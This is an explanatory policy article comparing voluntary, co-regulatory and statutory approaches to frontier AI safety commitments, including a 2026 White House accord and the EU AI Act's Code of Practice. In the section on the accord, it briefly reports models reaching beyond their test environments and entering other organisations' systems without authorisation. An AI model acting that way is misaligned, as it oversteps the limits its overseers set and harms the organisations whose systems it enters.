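# Co-regulatory codes and enforceable standards for AI safety commitments

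## What codes, standards and penalties are

In AI policy, a safety commitment is a developer's stated promise about how it will test, secure, monitor or release its models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have made a growing number of these promises to governments and the public since 2023, and most carry no legal penalty if broken. Could governments turn them into standards that an outsider can measure and an authority can enforce, and would that require fines set in statute? Regulators of food plants, railways and broadcasters faced versions of both questions long before AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from those regulators.

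### How the commitments arose

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023 contain eight pledges by AI companies. The companies promised to red-team every major new release, which means having staff and outsiders deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. This testing would consider biological, chemical and cyber risks and the model's ability to copy itself. The companies also promised to guard unreleased models against theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. The pledges covered only models more powerful overall than the best one the company already had. The companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

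Some developers also wrote their own rules in safety frameworks, which are published documents describing how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already had one by May 2024, when 20 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around an international summit in Seoul and pledged to set up a process for managing risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of nine laws, bills and pledges, counts the Seoul text among the two lightest and suggests that it reflects negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The practice still spread, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

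### Who writes the rule, who checks it and who can punish a breach

Australia's broadcasters and telephone companies work largely under codes that their own industries write. *Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015), a paper by their regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), places regulatory arrangements on a continuum from no regulation to direct regulation by government.

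| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks compliance | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The industry | The industry, through its own association or a complaints scheme | The industry alone |
| Quasi-regulation | The industry, with government help or pressure | Usually the industry | No public authority has a formal enforcement role |
| Co-regulation | The industry, in consultation with government | The industry first, with a regulator behind it | A regulator, under legislation |
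| Direct regulation | The legislature or a regulator | A regulator | A regulator or a court |

A framework that a developer writes for itself belongs in the top row. The White House pledges belong in the second, because ACMA lists agreements between industry and government as quasi-regulation. Co-regulation takes several forms. A statute may enforce a code only against the companies that subscribe to it, reserve a power to make the code mandatory, or require an industry to write a code and impose one if it fails to. In Australian broadcasting, stations write the code and register it with the regulator. Viewers complain first to the station, then to the regulator if the station's answer does not satisfy them. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is also co-regulation, because signing is voluntary but, as *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) points out,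 the code draws its authority from enforceable legislation.

Codes of practice exist at most points on the continuum, and the arrangements differ most in how they secure compliance. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the word "code" about whether anyone can punish a breach.

ACMA also lists the conditions under which the lighter arrangements tend to work, and frontier AI meets some of them and badly fails others. AI has a small number of companies with wide coverage of the industry, and it changes fast enough that static rules go stale, both of which favour the lighter arrangements. But the conditions also include products that are alike and easy to compare, and ACMA suggests direct regulation where there is serious risk to public health or safety, which is the kind of risk that safety frameworks exist to address.

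### Three kinds of standard, applied to one promise

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. A design standard, which they call technology-based, applies when the company acts and prescribes a particular technique or safeguard. A performance standard specifies the result and lets the company choose the method. A management-based standard applies at the planning stage and requires the company to assess its own risks, write procedures to deal with them, and usually keep records that someone else can inspect.

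One White House pledge is to prevent theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights the crown jewels of a developer's work. The pledge mixes the three kinds of standard. Limiting access to staff whose jobs require it is a loose design rule. Having a "robust" programme to detect insider threats is a management duty. Providing an "appropriately secure environment" comes closest to a performance standard, but the pledge doesn't specify what result would count as appropriate.

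A stricter design standard would name the safeguard, for instance by requiring that the weights stay on machines with no internet connection. An inspector could check that quickly, but a rule that names one safeguard closes only the routes of attack which that safeguard blocks. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on the subject, puts the number of distinct routes at 38.

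A performance standard would instead name the attacker the company must be able to keep out. The RAND report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides a scale of five security levels for this. *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a system at level 1 can at best fend off amateurs, level 3 concerns criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 concerns a state that has made the company its priority target. A requirement to "protect the weights to level 3" would specify the result but not the method.

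It would be hard to tell whether the company had met the standard. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) distinguishes harms that a regulator can measure as they happen, such as smoke from a monitored chimney, from rare catastrophes, where the regulator has to predict performance because there is nothing yet to measure. Theft of model weights is in the second group. A year without a known theft may mean good defences, no serious attempt, or a theft that nobody noticed, so the regulator would have to rely on simulated attacks and expert judgement.

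Under a management-based standard, the developer would identify the routes of attack itself, choose a defence for each, test the defences, record the results and revise the plan when something failed. Food safety rules for American meat and poultry plants work this way. Each plant must identify every point in production where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and write down what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit. The plant does not need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. A plant breaks the rule if its plan falls short of the requirements or it ships contaminated food.

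Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI regulation should rely mainly on rules of this type. They say AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for a regulator to specify designs or uniform performance tests in advance, and that the companies know far more about their systems than the regulator does. They cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food rules took effect, but add that good results are never guaranteed. They also allow for narrower prescriptive rules, such as a required response when a user asks a chatbot how to self-harm.

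The argument from variety is strong for the many uses of a general model. It is weaker for theft of weights, which is much the same at every company. A legislature could reasonably set a performance standard for theft and leave misuse to management-based rules. Coglianese and Lazer concede that nobody can define good management very precisely, which is a weakness of management-based rules. A developer could maintain an impeccable plan and still have its weights stolen.

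Safety frameworks and most of the laws that build on them are management-based. CSIS compared nine texts and found four measures in all of them: a framework, its publication, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks identified.

### Precision, checking, authority and penalty

People who argue about whether a commitment is "enforceable" are often arguing about different things. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, for example, a paper of 2020, builds penalties into its very definition of prescriptive regulation. It helps to ask four questions separately:

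1. Is the promise precise enough for two informed readers to agree on what would break it?
2. Can someone outside the company check whether the company has kept it?
3. Does anyone have authority to act on a breach?
4. Does legislation attach a penalty to that particular breach?

Rules vary in how precise they are. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of plants growing beside a railway. One rule might require that the plants never become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, another that they stay at least three feet from the track. Both are performance standards, but only the first requires judgement to apply. The vague extreme is "Be safe," which one writer of a Mercatus Center paper often heard described at the US aviation regulator as the purest performance standard. Detail is usually added late in the process. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes regulations as more specific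 than the legislation above them, and voluntary technical standards as more specific still. A vague statute may therefore rest on exact standards that no legislature voted on.

Even a precise promise can be impossible to check. If a developer announced that it had reached security level 3 but let no outsider examine its security, the public could not test the claim. The speaker in *Security* put most frontier developers at around level 2 and moving towards level 3, but this was a personal estimate because the companies do not publish the information.

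Penalties can exist without precise standards. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the example of the many countries that prosecute companies whose accounts are not "true and fair". Prosecutors struggle because a defendant can nearly always find an eminent accountant to call its practices acceptable. A large fine attached to the phrase "appropriately secure" could be hard to enforce for the same reason.

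The combination that matters most for AI is the one with the first three properties and not the fourth. Suppose a developer promises that only named employees can copy its weights. An outside auditor reads the access logs, and a regulator may order the company to correct a lapse and may publish what it found, but no statute sets a fine for the lapse itself. That promise is precise, open to checking and backed by authority. Whether a statutory penalty would add enough to justify its cost is a separate question, and much of the disagreement over AI commitments comes down to it. (A statutory penalty is one that legislation lays down in advance for breach of a particular duty. The regulator may still have discretion over when to impose it.)

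### Responsive regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite have the best-known theory of how to combine penalties with cooperation. They propose that a regulator start with persuasion and escalate only when a company fails to respond, rather than choose between trusting companies and punishing them. In their example, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary shutdown and finally loss of the licence to operate. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most of the activity should take place at the bottom.

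They argue that it stays at the bottom because heavier sanctions are available above it. If the regulator can only negotiate, a company gains by stalling, because it postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. If each delay brings a heavier sanction, the company no longer gains by stalling. Having intermediate sanctions matters as much as having severe ones. A regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. For AI, this implies that one enormous fine, or a power to ban a model outright, might deter developers less than a series of smaller, escalating measures.

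Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found a group that had vast powers, such as closing down an insurer or halting production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them and worked by persuasion. This fits the theory, but they admit that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals any better than the others did. The study therefore establishes little more than that vast powers and persuasion occur together.

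They apply the same idea of escalation to whole industries. A government should prefer self-regulation, and move to something stricter if the industry abuses the privilege. The next step up is enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite first proposed in 1982. Each company writes rules to fit its own circumstances. After outside groups have had a chance to comment, a public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. It may not approve rules that fall below the legislature's minimum. The company pays for its own inspection unit, and government inspectors audit that unit's independence and toughness. If managers overrule the unit, its director must report this to the agency or face criminal liability. It is illegal for a company to break its approved rules.

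The argument for letting companies do so much of the work is that they have more capacity to inspect than government does. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite studied, head office sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. Company inspectors also tended to be better trained and to know where to look. But a purely voluntary programme tends to stop at the point where compliance begins to cost the company money in the long run, and public enforcement is meant to give the company a reason to go further.

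A safety framework resembles the first step in this scheme, because the developer writes its own rules. If the framework is voluntary, no agency approves those rules and no law punishes a breach of them. The theory supports keeping heavy sanctions in reserve, but it does not show that every commitment needs its own fine, and people who fully accept the theory can still disagree about which commitments should carry one.

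### The four positions

Defenders of voluntary commitments want them to carry no statutory penalties, so that companies can revise them as quickly as the technology changes. Supporters of a code backed by law, as in the European Union, want industry to help write the detailed measures and a public authority to enforce the underlying statute. Others would let each developer write its own safety framework, but require it to publish the framework and penalise it for departing from it. Advocates of binding standards want the legislature or a regulator to set requirements for every frontier developer and fine any company that fails to meet them.

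## The case for voluntary commitments

A person can think frontier AI is very dangerous and still want safety commitments to stay voluntary. Defenders of this view argue that developers know the technology best, that they can rewrite a voluntary rule in weeks, and that a law passed too early could lock in bad tests. They add that even without a regulator, a company's customers, investors, board and rivals can all punish it if it falls short.

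Developers build the models, run most of the tests on them and see the failures first. The American government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but people in the industry doubt that the center has the expertise or money to examine the newest models properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If they are right, a regulator writing rules today would have to use tests from the companies it regulates. A legislature could change that by paying for more experts, so this is mainly an argument for relying on voluntary commitments until it does.

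One argument for voluntary commitments is that AI advances faster than governments can legislate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this premise in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello, and writes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But he rejects the conclusion that commitments should be voluntary. He wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

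The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, gives the argument some support. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic's Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation in four cases. The Accord contains a promise about that problem, and the companies and the White House added deadlines about nine weeks after the signing. Congress rarely moves so fast, but companies can also drop a promise within weeks.

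The same incidents illustrate the worry about legislating too early. A legislature that wrote tests into a statute in 2023 would probably have concentrated on what a chatbot could tell its user. In 2026 the problems came from models that could use tools and networks, and they arose during the tests themselves. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis asks for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". The need to keep tests adaptable is a good reason not to name particular tests in a statute, but a much weaker reason to avoid a statute that states a duty and lets a regulator update the tests.

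Some defenders care more about the harm regulation could do to innovation and competitiveness. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, called "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation. He had also warned Trump that a planned order on model testing would hurt the United States in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. That order was itself voluntary and asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the companies had pushed for 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June stated that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported.

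The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes several ways a voluntary promise can gain force. Customers and government buyers can write it into their contracts, insurers can come to treat it as the industry's normal standard, and a company that breaks a public promise may face lawsuits. Investors had unusual leverage in September 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI both needed fresh capital before listing on the stock market, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI told the news agency that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which suggests that a company will sometimes make a real sacrifice without an order from a regulator.

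But investors reward a company for looking safe, and that makes the company safer only if outsiders can tell whether it actually is. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

### What the six companies signed

Six executives signed the Accord alongside Trump: Anthropic's Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, and neither is any Chinese developer. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) The text fills one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers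 of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also undertakes that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problem.
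3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Nearly all of this is management-based. The layers specify who must look for problems and who must be told about them, but they don't set a level of safety the company must reach. The exception is the promise about hacking, which requires a particular result, though the company still decides what access it "intended".

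The second layer resembles the company inspection units in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the team's reports go no higher than the board, and nobody has to tell a public agency when managers overrule the team.

The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they would carry out the controls and audits whether or not anyone required it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, points out that the codification clause gives no support to legislating now. The clause also contains no date or test for when to legislate. Defenders can reasonably answer that companies should try out the controls first, so that everyone learns which ones help and legislators can copy those. Arnold & Porter note that legislators and agencies often draft rules from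 prevailing industry practice.

Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He also described the Accord as "almost like a constitution", according to Kumari in *US AI accord*. "Morally binding" is more accurate, because courts enforce constitutions, while the Accord creates no legal duty of its own. A company that broke it would risk its reputation and whatever claims general law allows.

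On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. They are to consult companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027. The remit Trump announced does not include enforcing the Accord.

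### The deadlines of 3 December

The Accord originally had no dates. The task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026, and the White House published a set of deadlines that evening. Some are worded more firmly than others. CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, quoted the White House statement as saying that the signatories "committed" to one item and "will aim" to do another. For the remaining items, CNA used its own word, "agreed".

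| Deadline | Wording | What an outsider could check by then | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed to "form an internal team" | Whether the company says it has a team, and who leads it | The team's size, its powers and its distance from the staff who build the models |
| 31 December 2026 | They agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" | The auditor's name, if the company gives it | The auditor's qualifications, its access, its methods, and when it must finish |
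| 31 December 2026 | They agreed to announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" | Whether an announcement appeared, and what it contained | Which areas are critical, and how well the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | They "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" | Whether the company says it has standards, and their content if it publishes them | How high the minimum is, who sets it, and whether it is the same for all six |
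| 31 January 2027 | Each "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" | Whether the committee met, if the company discloses it | What makes a director independent, and what follows if the committee finds a failure |

The board meets to review the company's compliance with the Accord. But a company whose committee had not met by 31 January would not have broken any commitment, because it promised only to aim for that date.

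The December items are easier to check, but they show only whether a company has started. An organisation chart, a signed contract and a blog post could satisfy all three. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for completing their work. A company could therefore meet its December deadline and still have no completed audit by the following summer.

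The January standards matter most, but the word "internal" limits them. Sputnik International's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) describes them as "minimum standards for AI oversight", which suggests one minimum for the whole industry. The White House wording could equally mean that each of the six companies has its own minimum. If so, a company with a low minimum would meet the deadline as fully as one with a high minimum.

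### The argument for industry-led standards

Several developers want a common standard that they would largely write themselves. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for one in early September 2026, as Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. They said that industry practice evolves quickly enough to deal with the cybersecurity risks, and that developing it alongside government oversight would avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each company cuts its safety work for fear that a rival will do so first.

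Hassabis had already proposed a body to write such standards. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily share their models with it up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

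Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but by late September they were planning a standards body of their own, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). ETV Bharat, drawing on the same report in *The Information*, wrote that the body would be independent of government control and might open in late 2026 or early 2027. It would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and help developers test models before release. The companies had not decided whether it should also assess models itself.

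Common benchmarks would fill a gap in the Accord, but the change in who supervises the body that writes them matters a great deal. A body like FINRA is a form of co-regulation because a federal agency oversees it. Without the agency, it is self-regulation, in which the companies that must meet the benchmarks also pay for the organisation that writes them.

Meta does not want a joint body. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. He called the Accord "a significant positive step", and it fits his view fairly well because it starts from each company's responsibility for its own technology. But its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", which is closer to what the other developers want. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs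 have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

The fear of a race to the bottom is also in tension with the claim that rivals keep one another honest, because if competition reliably punished carelessness, nobody would need a common standard to prevent the race. Competition may well both encourage carelessness and discourage it. On 12 September Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Seventeen days later all six signatories of the Accord promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The timing is consistent with the idea that a company can raise expectations for its rivals, but it doesn't prove that the announcement led to the promise, since OpenAI was also arguing for independent auditors that month. None of the other signatories had to match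 the access that Anthropic offered.

### Whether publicity can replace a penalty

The Accord contains no common metric. The auditor is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If one developer designs its controls to catch nearly every attempt by a model to leave its test environment, and another designs them to catch half, both could pass the audit.

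The Accord also sets no qualifications for auditors. Kumari notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could hire a firm with long experience of testing frontier models or one with none. The December wording, as CNA quoted it, drops the word "independent" from the description of the auditor.

The consequences of a breach are also unclear, as The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) pointed out after the December meeting. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, had earlier called the June testing order a step in the right direction, but said that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the government needs power to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

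Defenders have two replies. The first is that critics are asking for detail too early, because the signatories have promised minimum standards by 31 January 2027 that might supply it. This is partly fair, and none of the deadlines had passed as of 6 December 2026. But the promise covers standards for internal controls, not who is fit to audit a company or what happens after a breach, so even full compliance in January would answer only part of the objection.

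The other, more persuasive reply is that a dated public promise creates pressure of its own. Before 3 December a company could always say that it was working on its controls. From 1 January a journalist, customer or investor can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor, and a company without an answer will stand out beside any that have one. The task force's report is due a day or so after the January deadlines, which gives officials an obvious occasion to comment on who has met them.

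Pressure of this kind depends on information, and the federal government's own voluntary scheme is a discouraging precedent. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether companies were following it. The Accord could have a similar problem, because neither its text nor the December deadlines require a company to publish its internal standards or its auditor's findings.

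Publication matters just as much to the argument that voluntary rules are a trial run for law, because legislators need to know which controls worked before they can copy them. Nothing in the Accord prevents a signatory that wanted to make the case for voluntary commitments from publishing its standards in January and its first audit when the auditor finishes.

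## The case for a code backed by law, as in the European Union

Under the White House Accord, outsiders learn whether a company has kept its commitments only if the company chooses to tell them. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lets a public authority demand the evidence. Supporters of this kind of co-regulation want a statute to set a few broad duties for every frontier developer, while independent experts and the companies work out what the duties mean in practice. The experts and companies can then revise the details as the technology changes, without a parliament having to amend the law.

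Putting the tests in a code rather than in the law deals fairly well with the worry that the law would soon go out of date. A common duty should also slow any race to the bottom, because a company that cuts its safety work to catch up with a rival risks a fine. But companies and regulators can disagree about how much of the long code, which binds nobody directly, to read into the short law that binds everyone.

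### What the Act requires and where the detail comes from

Under the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Article 53 sets out the companies' basic duties, which are to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

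Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable ones. The company must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which include deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from developing the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against attack.

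These harms include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Informed readers could easily disagree about what would breach these duties. "Adequate" protection is no more exact than the "appropriately secure environment" in the White House pledges of 2023. The Act therefore provides for codes of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organises the drafting and may invite companies and national authorities to take part, with support from academics and civil society. A code should contain commitments or measures, with performance indicators where appropriate, and the Commission publishes its view of whether the code is adequate. If the drafters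 had missed the August 2025 deadline, or the AI Office had found their code inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself under *Article 56*, so companies that refused to cooperate risked getting rules they had not helped write.

### What a signatory gets

Until a harmonised standard exists, signatories of the EU Code "may rely on" it "to demonstrate compliance", in the wording of Article 55 that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, but the regulator can still decide that they haven't complied. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The Act grants a "presumption of conformity" only to companies that comply with such a standard, which means that the regulator must treat them as compliant unless there is proof that they aren't. Summaries of the Act often wrongly credit signatories of the Code with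 this presumption.

Signing still has practical value. A signatory knows which documents the AI Office expects. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

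The Commission can fine a signatory only for breaching the Act or obstructing an investigation, not for breaching the Code itself. A signatory that sends the AI Office a document a week late, for example, has broken a commitment, but that alone is not grounds for a fine. The Code adds precision to the Act, which provides the checking, authority and penalties that the Code lacks.

### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

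Thirteen independent experts chaired the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers, rights holders and campaign groups commented on successive drafts. The industry could argue with the drafters but did not write the code itself, whereas Australia's broadcasters write their own.

The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The delay gives some reason to doubt that a code can keep pace with AI, although a revision should go faster because it would start from an existing text.

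Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Fourteen months later, Meta signed the voluntary White House Accord.

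### What the Safety and Security chapter asks for

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The table draws mainly on the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Commitment | What the signatory undertakes to do |
|---|---|
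| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write a framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it |
| 2. Risk identification | List the possible systemic risks and develop scenarios for each |
| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be, monitor the model after release, and give independent evaluators free access |
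| 4. Risk acceptance | Define tiers of risk with safety margins, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Build in safeguards such as data filtering, training the model to refuse, and release in stages |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access |
| 7. Model Reports | Report to the AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards before release, and update the report |
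| 8. Responsibility for risk | Decide who in the company answers for systemic risk, and give them adequate resources |
| 9. Serious incidents | Report incidents by set deadlines, for example within two days if one affects critical infrastructure |
| 10. Records and publication | Keep records for at least ten years, and publish summaries where this helps to reduce risk |

Most of these are management-based standards. Commitment 4 comes closest to a performance standard because it forbids the company to proceed when a risk is unacceptable, but the company writes the criteria for what is acceptable. The deadlines are much more exact, so an official who receives a framework on the ninth business day knows that the company is late.

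The chapter has much in common with Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency approves the rules in advance. The AI Office receives a company's framework and can challenge it, but the company does not have to wait for approval before releasing a model.

### Commitment 8, from text to proof

A commitment to manage risk responsibly sounds almost impossible to check. Commitment 8 makes part of it checkable by asking who is responsible. Measure 8.1 requires the company to allocate four responsibilities:

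- Risk oversight means supervising the whole process, normally through a committee of the board.
- Risk ownership means managing the risks day to day, and it falls to the executives whose research and products create them.
- Risk support and monitoring means helping those executives and keeping watch on them, typically through a chief risk officer.
- Risk assurance means telling the board whether the process works, through internal auditors and sometimes outside ones.

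Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, the company should also promote a healthy risk culture.

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a guide to the Code's measures on allocating responsibility for risk. It interprets the measures as a court would read a statute, by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also turns Measure 8.1 into a detailed checklist, concentrating on that measure because it most needs clarification. Even a fairly concrete part of the Code still needed explaining fifteen months after the Code was published, but the Commission could explain it without reopening the Code or the Act, which is how supporters of co-regulation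 want the system to work.

The first evidence of compliance is the company's framework, which must describe how it has allocated the four responsibilities. The company files the framework through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission also uses for model and incident reports. An official can then compare the description with the checklist. For instance, under the Code, a company is presumed to meet Measure 8.1 if, among other things, the executive who monitors the risks does not also run research or product development. An organisation chart would normally show whether those roles are separate. If the official suspected that the executive monitoring the risks had no staff, the AI Office could ask for budgets and staffing records.

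A healthy risk culture is much harder to document. No filing will show that executives ignore the risk officer, and the best evidence would probably come from an employee. The AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower channel, which may be more useful for Measure 8.3 than any checklist.

The White House Accord asks for a similar structure, but none of its signatories has to file a description of it with anyone.

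### What the AI Office can do when it has doubts

The AI Office prefers to start by talking. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with companies a "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Those powers escalate in roughly the way that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend:

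1. Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents and information.
2. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the information is insufficient, or if its scientific advisers formally warn of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Article 93 lets it require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
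4. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion, by Christoph's estimate. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for companies that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model, as Mondaq also reports, although Christoph puts that ceiling at 1%. With a lower ceiling, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to withhold the information.

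Article 93 also contains the Act's most direct way of turning a promise into an enforceable rule. During a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, a company can offer commitments to address the risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The company can propose a remedy that suits its own systems, and the Commission can hold it to a specific duty without new legislation. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases in the same way. The Commission can use this power only after it has identified a concern, however, so the power cannot replace general rules for the whole industry.

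### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties had applied to new models for a year by then, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

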